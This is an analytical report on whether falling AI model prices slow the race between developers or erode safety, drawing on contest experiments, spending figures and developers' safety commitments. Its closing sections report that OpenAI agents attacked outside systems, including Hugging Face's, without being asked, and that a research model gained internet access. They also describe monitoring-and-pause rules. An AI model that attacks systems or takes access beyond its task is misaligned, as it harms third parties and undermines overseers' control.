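Fernández Domingos and Han analysed 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round on. The last two columns of the table give the expected points per player in a nine-round race, which is the average length.

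| Maximum risk | Players | Unsafe moves | Expected points if both are always safe | Expected points if both are always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 59 | 7 |

Before collecting data, they made two predictions that did not hold up: that people would play safe more often at 90 percent than at 60, and that a player's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would affect how often that player hurried.

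The 10 percent version was added after the first results were in. People hurried more in it than in the 60 percent version, but 69 percent of them came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent version. The difference in behaviour is no longer statistically clear when the analysis allows for nationality and for the pairing of players.

Hurrying at 90 percent is less foolish than it looks in the table. A player whose rival always plays safe can win the whole prize with one unsafe move in nine rounds, at a risk of only 10 percent, but the rival can do the same.

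### Copying and catching up

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. The next table lists the main ones as logistic regression coefficients, where a positive number means unsafe moves become more likely. The *p* value is the chance of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect. The last column comes from the type of model they had committed to in advance, which allows each pair its own general level of unsafe play.

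| What might predict an unsafe move | Main model | Main model, allowing for first move | Model chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival's last move was unsafe | 0.640 (*p* = 0.001) | 0.607 (*p* = 0.002) | 0.282 (*p* = 0.057) |
| Being one step further ahead, after both played safe | −0.238 (*p* = 0.113) | −0.296 (*p* = 0.048) | −0.286 (*p* = 0.064) |
| Change in that effect if the player's own last move was unsafe | 0.448 (*p* = 0.016) | 0.466 (*p* = 0.011) | 0.350 (*p* = 0.083) |

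The firmest result is that players copy their rivals. A coefficient of 0.607 means that a player with an even chance of hurrying would hurry 65 percent of the time after seeing the rival do so. With the smaller coefficient in the last column, the figure would be 57 percent. This difference does not necessarily weaken the finding, because strangers paired at random can develop a shared habit only by influencing each other, unless people who logged on at the same time were already alike.

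The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is fragile. It is significant at the 5 percent level in only one of these models, and barely so. It also holds mainly after rounds in which both players were careful. Adding −0.296 and 0.466 gives 0.17, so among players who had just made an unsafe move, those who were ahead were slightly *more* likely to make another. In a simpler model that ignores the previous round's combination of moves, the estimate has the opposite sign, at 0.106. Unsafe moves put players ahead, so players who habitually make them tend to be leading, and it is hard to separate their habit from the effect of their position.

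A 2003 experiment by Vandegrift and Brown, described in *Grind or Gamble?* (Andersson, Holm and Wengström, 2016), provides some support for the idea. Players could switch to a riskier way of competing after several rounds, and those who had been losing were especially likely to do so.

If AI developers behaved like these players, commoditization would be bad for safety. Rivals that are close together and keep overtaking each other spend a lot of time slightly behind, and each can see what the other has just released, so one rushed release could set off several more. But developers would copy caution too, so one that visibly took its time might slow others down.

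However, this is weak evidence about commoditization. Fernández Domingos and Han never varied the prize, and every player had exactly one rival, so the experiment can't test the prize effect or the crowding effect. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI catastrophe would also hurt rivals and everyone else. The players also decided alone, without a board, investors or a safety team to argue with.

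### Experiments that changed the prize

Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2018), in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, tested how price competition between equally advanced firms affects the pace of innovation. Players paid for research that could move them up one step of technology, and "more competition" meant lower earnings for two firms on the same step. With more competition, firms on the same step invested significantly more in research, and firms that had fallen behind invested less. Both results match the innovation theory that Aghion had helped to develop. The game included no risk of harm to others, so it is evidence about how competition affects speed but not how it affects caution.

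Andersson and colleagues kept the total prize money fixed and changed how three contestants divided it. Their instructions described a contest to fire an old cannon the furthest. A contestant could pay to move the cannon forward, which represented effort and improved every shot, or pay to lengthen its barrel, which represented gambling and made very long and very short shots both more likely. Each choice was on a scale from 0 to 30. All 237 subjects played under each of the four ways of dividing the prize money, which totaled 360 Danish crowns, about $61 at the time.

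| First / second / third prize | Effort | Effort predicted | Gambling | Gambling predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 / 0 / 0 | 17.5 | 30 | 5.5 | 10 |
| 210 / 120 / 30 | 17.3 | 18 | 4.8 | 0 |
| 180 / 180 / 0 | 17.1 | 18 | 3.8 | 0 |
| 150 / 120 / 90 | 13.8 | 6 | 3.9 | 0 |

When the top two shared the money equally, people gambled about 30 percent less than when the winner took everything, and they worked just as hard. This is the best laboratory evidence for the prize effect, and it suggests that a smaller reward for coming first can reduce recklessness without reducing effort. Commoditization could produce something like the equal split (third row) if the two best developers divide the market. If customers can switch freely and all go to whichever model is slightly better, the market would be closer to winner-take-all (first row).

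The experiment kept the total payoff fixed, so it is weak evidence about a price war that shrinks the total. Gambling also cost contestants money and harmed no one else, whereas skipping a safety test saves a developer money and may harm many people.

People responded to the prizes much less than theory predicted. Across the four schemes, predicted effort varied by 24 points and actual effort by 3.7. *Incentives and Motivation in Dynamic Contests* (Klein and Schmutzler, 2021) compared one large prize that counted past performance with a series of small prizes. The large prize drew more effort, as expected, but the increase was again smaller than the model implied. So the formal race models may well be right about the direction of the prize effect but overstate its size. However, executives with billions at stake might calculate more carefully than students, and in the cannon contest, effort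 under the flattest scheme did move toward the prediction over five rounds.

Klein and Schmutzler also found that the kind of prize affected how laggards behaved. With repeated small prizes, people who had lost the first round later tried harder than winners who had made the same first-round effort, which Klein and Schmutzler call a revenge effect. With one large prize, laggards were intimidated instead. The AI market of September 2026 looks more like the series of small prizes, since each premium lasted a few weeks before developers could compete for another. If the comparison holds, falling behind for a month would not make a developer give up.

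Andersson and colleagues report that Eriksen and Kvaløy (2016) found people took bigger risks in a betting contest when there were more contestants, and also after learning how the previous round's winner had played. The best strategy was to risk nothing, so every bet was a mistake. The crowding effect in the race models comes from rational calculation, but this result suggests that having more rivals may also make people worse at calculating.

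### When the harm falls on a bystander

Unlike in those contests, trades could harm bystanders in the market that Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015) set up for *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* They ran the experiment first in Switzerland and then in China, and an earlier paper of the same name by Bartling and Weber (2013) gives the Swiss numbers. The market had six sellers, five buyers and five bystanders, and each seller offered one product. A harmful product cost nothing to make and took 60 points from a bystander, while a harmless one cost 10 points to make. Either was worth 50 points to the buyer.

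Over 24 rounds, 44 percent of the products sold were harmless, whereas purely selfish traders would have exchanged only the harmful product, at a price of zero. By the end, buyers were paying almost 5 points extra for the harmless products, so buyers and sellers split the cost of avoiding harm about equally.

Bartling and Weber then raised the number of sellers to eight. Prices fell, as expected, but the harmless product's share rose to 54 percent. The comparison included only 13 markets, so that rise could easily be chance, but there is no sign that lower profits for sellers made harmful trades more common. Bartling and Weber suggest that lower prices made buyers more willing to spend some of the money they saved on sparing the bystander.

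Cheaper AI models could have the same effect on their buyers only if those buyers could tell which developer is careful. In two further versions of the market, buyers had to press a button to find out which products were harmful. They did so 73 percent of the time when it was free and 42 percent when it cost one point. The harmless product's share fell surprisingly little, staying at about 40 percent. But the button was always right, and AI buyers have no equally reliable way to check a developer's precautions against catastrophe. The sellers were also never short of cash, because they started every round with 100 points regardless of earlier earnings.

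FORRT's replication database entry *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* records one successful replication of the experiment, from 2019. Traders in that replication were nearly as willing to avoid harm spread over many people as harm to a few. This is relevant to AI because much of the possible harm is diffuse. Pigors and Rockenbach (2015) likewise found that when suppliers competed, responsible ones earned more as long as they didn't charge too much.

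Harmful products were significantly more common in the Chinese markets than in the Swiss ones, although people in the two countries showed equal concern for others when they decided outside a market. In both countries, buyers showed less concern than people who faced the same choice outside a market. The Swiss result may therefore not carry over to a market with different habits, and American AI companies are very different from the Zurich students in the experiment.

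Any single experiment of this kind is weak evidence. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, had 45 research teams each design an experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour, and randomly assigned 18,123 people to the designs. On average, competition made behaviour worse by 0.09 of a standard deviation, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 47th. Eight designs produced a negative effect that was significant at the 5 percent level, and two produced a positive one. The standard deviation of the true effect across designs was about twice the average effect. Most of the teams measured cheating or generosity, which may have little to do with how a company tests software.

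### The missing experiment

A better test would combine the race with a shared disaster. Players would still choose between safe and unsafe moves, but each unsafe move would raise the chance of a disaster that wipes out everyone's earnings and a charity donation representing the outside world. The payments below are one possibility.

| Version | Winner gets | Each loser gets |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | £8 | £4 |
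| Smaller prize | £6 | £4 |
| All profits halved | £4 | £2 |

Comparing the first two rows would isolate the prize effect. Comparing the first and third would test whether a general fall in profits changes behavior; in several race models it does not. The researchers would run each version with two players and again with five, to measure the effect of crowding separately. Five players would create more danger than two even if nobody behaved differently, so they would have to compare the share of unsafe moves rather than the number of disasters. They should also run a five-player version in which each unsafe move adds only two-fifths as much risk.

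Each version would need about 175 groups to give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two versions. The six main versions would require roughly 3,700 people, a fifth as many as Huber and colleagues recruited, and at most about £15,000 in prizes. Given what Huber and colleagues found, several teams should design their own variants. In at least one variant, players should have to pay for precautions from their earnings so far and drop out when the money runs out, because none of the experiments above tested this.

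## Who kept racing and who dropped out as prices fell

AI model prices have fallen sharply three times since 2024, in a price war in China, with the release of DeepSeek's R1 model, and in the American price cuts of 2026. If a smaller prize weakens the reason to race, we would expect developers to have spent less on frontier models after these falls, and some to have stopped training them.

### China's price war of 2024

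On May 15, 2024, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, began selling access to its Doubao Pro model for 0.8 yuan ($0.11) per million tokens. The company said this was 99 percent below what businesses usually paid (Lim, 2024, *The race to lead China’s AI sector heats up*). Six days later, Alibaba cut the price of its Qwen-Long model from 20 yuan to 0.5. Four hours after that, Baidu responded by making two of its smaller models free (KrASIA, *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China*).

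These companies had income from other businesses. Six start-ups known as the "AI tigers" (Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun, Baichuan and 01.AI) had little to sell except their models. An account manager at one AI firm, quoted by KrASIA, said most AI companies' revenue from business customers halved in the first half of 2024. The price war can't explain the whole drop, because it began only six weeks before the period ended. Free models had already been hurting sales. After Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, one customer cut its offer to a Chinese start-up by 90%.

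By the autumn, two of the six had scaled back pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. In January 2025, 01.AI acknowledged its own cutback. Its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, said in KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI’s pivot* that only technology giants could afford to train very large models. Alibaba made offers to the staff who had worked on 01.AI's very large models, and 01.AI kept to smaller models for particular industries.

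In another interview, reposted by Longport, Lee said that no company should cling to pre-training once its results no longer beat open models. The same reasoning underlies the LessWrong formula, in which a company can charge only for the improvement over the best free model. This makes 01.AI the clearest example of the prize effect in these three episodes. 01.AI told its teams about the retreat in mid-December 2024, before DeepSeek released V3 or R1, the models that made it famous, although The Next Web blames DeepSeek's open-weight releases for the retreat.

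Most of the others carried on:

| Start-up | Position in mid-2025 | Some of its backers |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Released Kimi K2 | Alibaba |
| Zhipu, renamed Z.ai | Released GLM-4.5 | Alibaba |
| MiniMax | Released M1 and prepared to sell shares | Alibaba, Tencent |
| StepFun | Released Step-3 | A Shanghai state investment company |
| Baichuan | Absent from the new round of releases | Alibaba, Tencent |
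| 01.AI | No longer training very large models | Alibaba |

Sales did not pay for this. Zhipu lost 2.36 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, about twelve times its revenue of 191 million, according to Caixin Global (2025). Alibaba invested about $0.8 billion for about 36 percent of Moonshot, according to its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* (2024). Much of Alibaba's support for start-ups came as credits for its own cloud services, according to Futu's *Alibaba leverages cloud business to become a leading AI investor in China*. Alibaba was therefore reducing the start-ups' income with its low prices while paying for them to keep training. But Alibaba also backed 01.AI, which dropped out anyway, so a rich investor was not enough to keep a start-up in the race.

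The start-ups that stayed seem to have hurried more. Investors had little revenue to judge them by, and one told reporters in 2024 that a company would have to match OpenAI's latest model, o1, to excite anyone. KrASIA's *China’s “AI tigers” return to the ring* describes one result, from July 2025. Z.ai had been training GLM-4.5 for weeks when Moonshot released Kimi K2, which was better at coding than Z.ai had expected, so Z.ai rushed the final month of training to catch up. This resembles the innovation models, in which a price war between equals gave each firm more reason to pull ahead. According to Cheng (2024), in *LLM price war sees cream rise to top*, start-up executives predicted a month into the price war that it would bring more advanced models sooner, though they had reason to say so publicly whether or not they believed it.

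Cheap models also attracted newcomers. After R1, the phone maker Xiaomi, the delivery company Meituan and the social media companies Xiaohongshu and Bilibili began training their own models, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*. All four had previously focused on building applications. Not all of their models were near the frontier, but their entry is an example of the crowding effect, and they outnumbered the two tigers that had dropped back. eWeek's *DeepSeek V4 Pushes China’s AI Rivals to Slash Prices* reports that Xiaomi later cut its own prices by 99 percent in a price war that followed the release of DeepSeek V4.

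In March 2025, Lee predicted that the field would shrink, with three developers dominating in China (DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance) and four in the United States (TechNode, 2025). Moonshot was not on his list, but sixteen months later it was still releasing models strong enough to worry American developers.

### Western start-ups ran short of capital

Three well-funded American start-ups also gave up training general models in 2024, and falling prices had little to do with at least two of those decisions.

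Inflection raised $1.3 billion in June 2023. In March 2024, less than two weeks after Inflection released a model it considered close to GPT-4, Microsoft hired two of the company's founders and most of its staff. Microsoft also paid about $650 million, mainly to license Inflection's technology. Inflection's main product was a free chatbot called Pi, so a price war could hardly have reduced its income, but it had no business that could pay for the next, larger model.

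Adept, which was building AI agents for office work, lost its leaders to Amazon that June. It said its original plan would have required spending much of its attention on raising money for models. In August Google rehired the founders of Character.AI, a maker of role-playing chatbots, and paid about $2.7 billion to license its technology. Character.AI then switched to other developers' models. Commoditization probably contributed to that switch, because a company can more easily stop training its own models when it can get good ones elsewhere.

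Researchers at the companies that dropped out mostly kept working on large models for richer employers, as 01.AI's did at Alibaba. Such exits reduce the number of competitors without reducing the total effort much, and they may speed up the researchers' work by giving them more computing power. That isn't necessarily bad for safety, since in several models of AI races a few well-resourced developers are less dangerous than many poor ones. But these exits are not a sign that the race is slowing because the prize has shrunk.

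### DeepSeek's shock and the spending that followed

Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent on January 27, 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1. The company lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss in American history, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. Investors apparently expected developers to buy fewer chips, either because a good model now needed less computing power or because selling models would no longer bring in enough money to pay for it.

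Within two weeks, the biggest buyers instead announced plans to spend more. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta had spent $246 billion in 2024 on capital expenditure, meaning long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. They planned to spend more than $320 billion in 2025, according to The Irish Times' *Big Tech lines up over $300bn in AI spending for 2025* (2025).

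Some of these plans predated the shock. Microsoft had announced its $80 billion at the start of January, and Meta had given its figure three days before Nvidia's shares fell. The announcements therefore show that the companies didn't change their minds, but don't prove that cheap models encouraged them. Their later spending is better evidence. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the four companies' spending in the third quarter of 2026 at over $210 billion, up 84 percent from a year earlier. That implies about $114 billion in the third quarter of 2025, an annual rate more than 40 percent above what they had planned in February.

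Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, argued that DeepSeek would increase demand by showing how to make AI cheaper. Shareholders were less sure, and Alphabet and Microsoft each lost about $200 billion in value after reporting their results. One fund manager warned that cheaper and more commoditized models would probably make investors more nervous about the spending. The companies went ahead with it anyway, and could ignore nervous shareholders for a while because their older businesses brought in enough cash to pay for the data centres.

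### Spending during the price war of 2026

The same four companies raised their spending plans again in 2026. The table combines Fitzgerald's figures with Microsoft's quarterly spending from *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). Amounts are in billions of dollars, and Microsoft's growth figure is the total minus the other three companies' figures.

| | Plan for 2026, as of January | As of July | As of October | Spent in the third quarter | Growth in a year |
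|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 | 78.7 | 118% |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 | 51.4 | 114% |
| Microsoft | 140 or more | 175 | 170 | 45.2 | About 30% |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 | 34.9 | 80% |

Nearly all of the increase in investment plans came before August, and OpenAI did not make its 80 percent price cut until July 30. The plans hardly changed between July and October, and Microsoft made its small reduction because suppliers delivered late. So the price war did not lower investment in 2026 or visibly raise it. But data centres take years to plan, so three months is a short time in which to see a response. The companies' early comments about 2027 all suggested higher spending, and Fitzgerald thinks the combined total will probably reach a trillion dollars.

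SpaceX's AI arm, which makes Grok, spent $16.4 billion on capital expenditure in the quarter, more than twice its revenue of $7.56 billion (EconoTimes, *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex*, 2026). Some of that revenue came from renting out computers. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) also mentions reported deals with Anthropic and Google. A new SpaceX data centre may therefore speed up work on a rival's models instead of Grok.

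Capital expenditure is a poor measure of how hard any of these companies is racing. The same data centre can train a new model or serve customers of an old one, and about a third of Amazon's spending wasn't for its cloud business.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computers, so their spending appears mainly as operating costs. Adding OpenAI's revenue to its adjusted operating loss gives costs of $16.8 billion in the second quarter and $20.9 billion in the third, an increase of 24 percent. Anthropic's operating expenses rose by 65 percent, from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion, according to Nolan, although $2 billion of that was the donation programme. Both totals combine research and training with the cost of serving customers, who were also using the models more. The increases rule out a general retreat, but either company could still have made a modest cut in training.

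OpenAI and Anthropic each released new models on four dates between June 26 and September 29, 2026. In the same weeks of 2025, each had done so on two, not counting specialized coding versions. More frequent releases don't prove that research sped up, because a developer can split the same progress into smaller steps to keep earning the brief premium on a new model. OpenAI's pauses in training in 2026 were for safety, not because of prices.

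### Why spending can rise while profits fall

A developer that lives on selling tokens should slow down when tokens stop paying. Few of the biggest spenders were in that position.

OpenAI comes closest among the leaders, and its investors were looking well beyond current sales. In November 2026 it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, while Anthropic sought $1.4 trillion in its share sale, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). OpenAI's valuation was about 31 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. That price would be justified if investors thought the company had a one in four chance of eventually being worth $5 trillion. A price war that cost it $10 billion this year would then lower their estimate of its value by less than 1 percent. But if the same price war convinced them that even the eventual winner would have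 to sell at cost, they would no longer expect the company to have any chance of reaching $5 trillion. A price collapse weakens this motive only when investors expect low profits to last, and in late 2026 they evidently didn't.

Conglomerates can pay for models with income from other businesses. Google has search advertising, Amazon has retail and cloud computing, and Meta has Facebook and Instagram. Cheap tokens don't reduce that income directly, and Google would need good models to defend search even if it never sold a token. Weakness in the older businesses does threaten this funding. In October 2026 Alphabet reported that search revenue grew 12 percent, down from 17 percent the quarter before, amid fears that AI was replacing search. Its shares fell almost 13 percent in a day, its largest one-day fall ever.

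The conglomerates also had less free cash flow, which is the cash a company has left after paying for its operations and investments. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' combined twelve-month total fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year, and Amazon, Google and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the latest quarter. InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026) reports that the conglomerates increasingly borrow or sell shares to pay for data centres. That makes them more dependent on investors' patience, as OpenAI already is.

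Some companies give models away to sell something else. Nvidia publishes open models because whoever runs them needs chips. Geopolitechs' *A CCTV conversation* describes how Alibaba gives away its Qwen models, from which outsiders have made about 180,000 variants, and sells hosted access through its cloud. Suppose a cloud provider spends $100 million training a model, gives it away, and sells an extra $500 million of computing at a gross margin of 30 percent. It earns $150 million on those sales, which leaves it $50 million ahead after the cost of training.

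Lower token prices don't hurt this provider and may help it by increasing use. But commoditization can undermine this motive too, when other developers release many good models for free. For example, if DeepSeek's model would have brought in $400 million of those sales anyway, the provider's own model adds only $100 million in sales, or $30 million in profit, and isn't worth training.

Governments have aims that don't depend on revenue. Fortune (2024) notes that Xi Jinping's administration made AI research a priority to rely less on Western technology. In 2025, a state investment company led StepFun's funding round. A price collapse might even strengthen governments' motive to compete. Kannegieter argues that once many developers can build equally good models, regulation gets harder and trying to out-build everyone else becomes more appealing to a government.

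A price collapse most discourages independent start-ups that sell access to their models and can't persuade anyone to cover their losses. These start-ups were the most likely to drop out in 2024, but they never set the pace at the frontier.

### Prices, or something else?

Small companies leaving while rich ones speed up looks like evidence about prices, but other things were changing at the same time.

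Microsoft's finance chief said in October 2026 that customers still wanted more computing than the company could supply, and revenue at its Azure cloud business had grown by 48 percent in a year. Much of the spending could therefore be an ordinary response to orders, but some of those orders come from the race. Angelo (2026), in *Big Tech’s $630 billion AI spree now rivals Sweden’s economy, unsettling investors*, attributes a doubling of Microsoft's order backlog to OpenAI, which pays for its computers partly with investors' money. If those investors stopped expecting a winner to emerge, some of the demand would disappear.

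Meta has no large cloud business, so demand from cloud customers can't explain why its capital expenditure rose by 80 percent in a year. It told investors that its Muse models are very expensive to run and will become profitable only once their revenue has grown. However, Meta also uses AI to sell advertising, which already makes money and may explain some of the spending.

Cheaper computing is a more serious complication, because prices can fall without reducing potential profits. According to KrASIA's 2024 article, the cost of running models in China had dropped by nearly 99 percent in a year, about as much as the largest price cuts. Meta expects to make Muse more than ten times cheaper to run within a year. If costs fall as fast as prices and customers use much more, a developer has no reason to slow down. The three episodes are therefore much better evidence about the effects of collapsing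 prices than about the effects of collapsing profits.

Belief in transformative AI may matter more than either. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as resting the business on "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and on the claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. For a company that believes this, token sales fund the race and are only a small part of what it hopes to win. The conglomerates' beliefs are harder to judge. Fitzgerald found no mentions of superintelligence on Amazon's or Google's earnings calls that October, but executives trying to calm shareholders would naturally talk about orders instead. SpaceX, by contrast, has renamed its AI segment Super Intelligence.

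The prize effect would make developers spend less than if prices had held, but nobody knows what Google or OpenAI would have spent in that case. Still, if the effect were strong enough to outweigh demand, cheaper computing and ambition, at least one of the leaders would have cut spending, and none did. In China, where prices fell furthest, four of the six start-ups kept training, and at least one of them rushed. The developers that stopped, in China and the West, did so mostly because of the cost of the next model. Alphabet kept its plan to spend up to $205 billion in 2026 even though, in October, its older business was under strain and its shareholders were in revolt.

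## What developers did about safety as prices fell

Alphabet tells shareholders months in advance how much it plans to spend on data centres, but neither it nor any other leading developer appears to publish a yearly safety budget in dollars. Totals for the whole industry circulate online, but most lack a source explaining what was counted, so they are too unreliable to use. The remaining evidence consists of a few figures for safety's share of computing power and some scattered remarks about staff.

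### What developers disclose about spending

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post, proposes ways for outsiders to follow what happens inside a developer. It reports that safety research took about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development in one week of July, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Within the research that AI itself carried out, the share was about 12 percent.

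Anthropic calls this figure conservative because it excludes work that makes models both more capable and safer, as well as the computing power used to run safety classifiers, the programs that screen for misuse. Safety research also tends to need less computing power than training does. These are fair points, but they mean Anthropic could report a higher share next year just by counting differently.

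*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If all of that had gone to research, a 6 percent share for safety would be about $600 million, or 3.5 percent of revenue. That is a rough ceiling on safety computing, because much of the spending went to serving customers, and salaries would be extra. Li Gan's race model gave safety research 5 percent of computing power, which now looks reasonable.

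In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. It dissolved the team in May 2024, and *Fortune* reported that year, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received the computing power. In August 2026 OpenAI estimated that its new safety monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). That estimate isn't comparable to Anthropic's 6 percent, which covers research and leaves out the classifiers.

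Evidence on safety staffing is limited. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *Fortune* in 2024 that about half of the roughly 30 people working on long-term safety at the company had left. This is one person's estimate, it covers only one kind of safety work, and there is no later figure to compare it with.

Anthropic's share prospectus treats safety mainly as a risk to investors. 虎嗅网's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) counts nine safety clauses, six of them about AI itself, including weapons development, cyberattacks and models that act on their own. Mowshowitz thinks the filing understates both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If so, the reason may be that a company selling shares wants to look normal, in which case the filing is a poor guide to what Anthropic would sacrifice.

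A common accounting method would help. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that every company log the jobs its chips run and publish the totals. They concede that the basic version couldn't verify a slowdown if companies tried to cheat, but think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. That would be accurate enough to verify their example, in which capabilities research drops from 66 to 20 percent of a company's computing power, but an error that large could hide Anthropic's entire safety share.

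So nobody outside these companies can say whether safety spending rose or fell while prices dropped. What the companies did is easier to follow.

### Less time to test

In April 2025, less than three months after DeepSeek released R1, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test new models for dangerous abilities from months to days. Some testers of the o3 model had less than a week, compared with about six months for GPT-4, and one person who had worked on GPT-4 said that testers had found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, said publicly that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time.

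A faster test isn't necessarily a worse one. Developers can use software to put ten thousand questions to a model overnight, and there is no good reason to do that by hand. But automated tests find the problems their designers thought to look for, and the GPT-4 tester was describing problems that took people weeks to notice.

Safety reports were also late or missing that spring and summer. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published a short report on it weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. OpenAI published no separate report for GPT-4.1 because it didn't consider it a frontier model. In July xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 without a safety report and published one in August.

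Anthropic's record that year was mixed. In May it put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 although it hadn't established that the model needed them, a precaution a developer under pressure might skip. Eight days before the launch, however, it had narrowed its security standard so it no longer covered theft by certain well-placed insiders.

A shortage of money does not seem to explain any of this. Google was extremely profitable. OpenAI was losing a great deal of money, but it had announced a $40 billion funding round less than two weeks before the *Financial Times* story, so it could afford testers. It lacked time because rivals were about to release something, and close competition creates that pressure whatever the profit margin.

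### Promises that depend on rivals

Most leading developers have a safety framework, a document that lists the dangerous abilities they will test for and the safeguards each would require. In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision to its framework saying that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) connects the change to commercial pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards at "a level more protective". Anthropic's framework had contained a similar provision since 2024.

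The case for such a clause is reasonable. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, a careful developer that refuses to provide it loses customers and protects hardly anyone. Kannegieter had much the same worry about commoditization.

These clauses become more dangerous as the number of rivals grows. Suppose each rival independently has a 10 percent chance in any year of releasing a high-risk model without proper safeguards. The chance that at least one does so is 27 percent with three rivals and 57 percent with eight. The developer's rules stay the same, but whether they apply depends on the least careful company in a larger field. OpenAI seems never to have announced using the clause.

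Anthropic went further in February 2026. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it not to train more dangerous models unless adequate safeguards were in place. The new version replaced that unilateral promise with regular risk reports and a published plan of safety goals. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) blames competitive pressure for the change. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, put it more mildly, telling *Time* that one company's commitments made little sense while its competitors raced ahead. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self improvement could end in lost human control*, the company's later position was that it would pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

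Falling prices do not appear to explain why Anthropic loosened its most important commitment. The company gave the presence of rivals as its reason, and its finances were improving faster than ever before. Subtracting the second quarter from 虎嗅网's half-year figures gives revenue of about $4.7 billion for the first quarter of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Anthropic still made an operating loss of about $1.7 billion that quarter, but its computing costs fell from 160 percent of revenue in 2025 to 48 percent in the first half of 2026.

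### The price war and the pauses

In the summer of 2026 the American price cuts and OpenAI's most visible acts of caution came within days of each other.

| Date in 2026 | Prices | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| July 20 | | OpenAI reports that it paused internal access to a model |
| July 30 | OpenAI cuts Luna by 80% | |
| August 18 | | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training |
| August 21 | OpenAI cuts Sol | |
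| September | Anthropic cuts Fable's cached rate | Dario Amodei calls for slower development |
| September 20 to October 1 | Both companies release cheaper models | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| September 29 | OpenAI releases GPT-6.1 Sol | Developers sign the White House Accord |
| November | | OpenAI describes its new safety cases, and Amodei proposes legislation |

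OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the July case, in which a model was trained to work on a task for a long time. During limited use inside the company, the model failed in ways that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI cut off access and built new tests from what it had seen. The response was careful, though the existing tests should ideally have found the problem.

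The August pause came after a more serious failure, in which a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Nobody had asked them to, and the attacks had nothing to do with their task. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company said its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), automated monitors must now alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and staff must stop the run if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes.

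Anthropic did not pause. It argued that its guardrails already prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Any simple theory about profits has trouble explaining why OpenAI stopped in a quarter when it was losing more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue, while Anthropic carried on just after reporting its first quarterly operating profit. The worst incident had happened at OpenAI, which explains the difference better than either company's finances do.

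OpenAI's next pause began on September 20, after a research model gained limited internet access, and lasted until October 1. It covered training and evaluation of the company's most capable models. During the pause, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, so pausing research on the strongest models did not slow the competition for customers. GPT-6.1 Sol replaced GPT-6 Sol after a week, which left little time to learn from one release before the next, although OpenAI could have been testing both for months.

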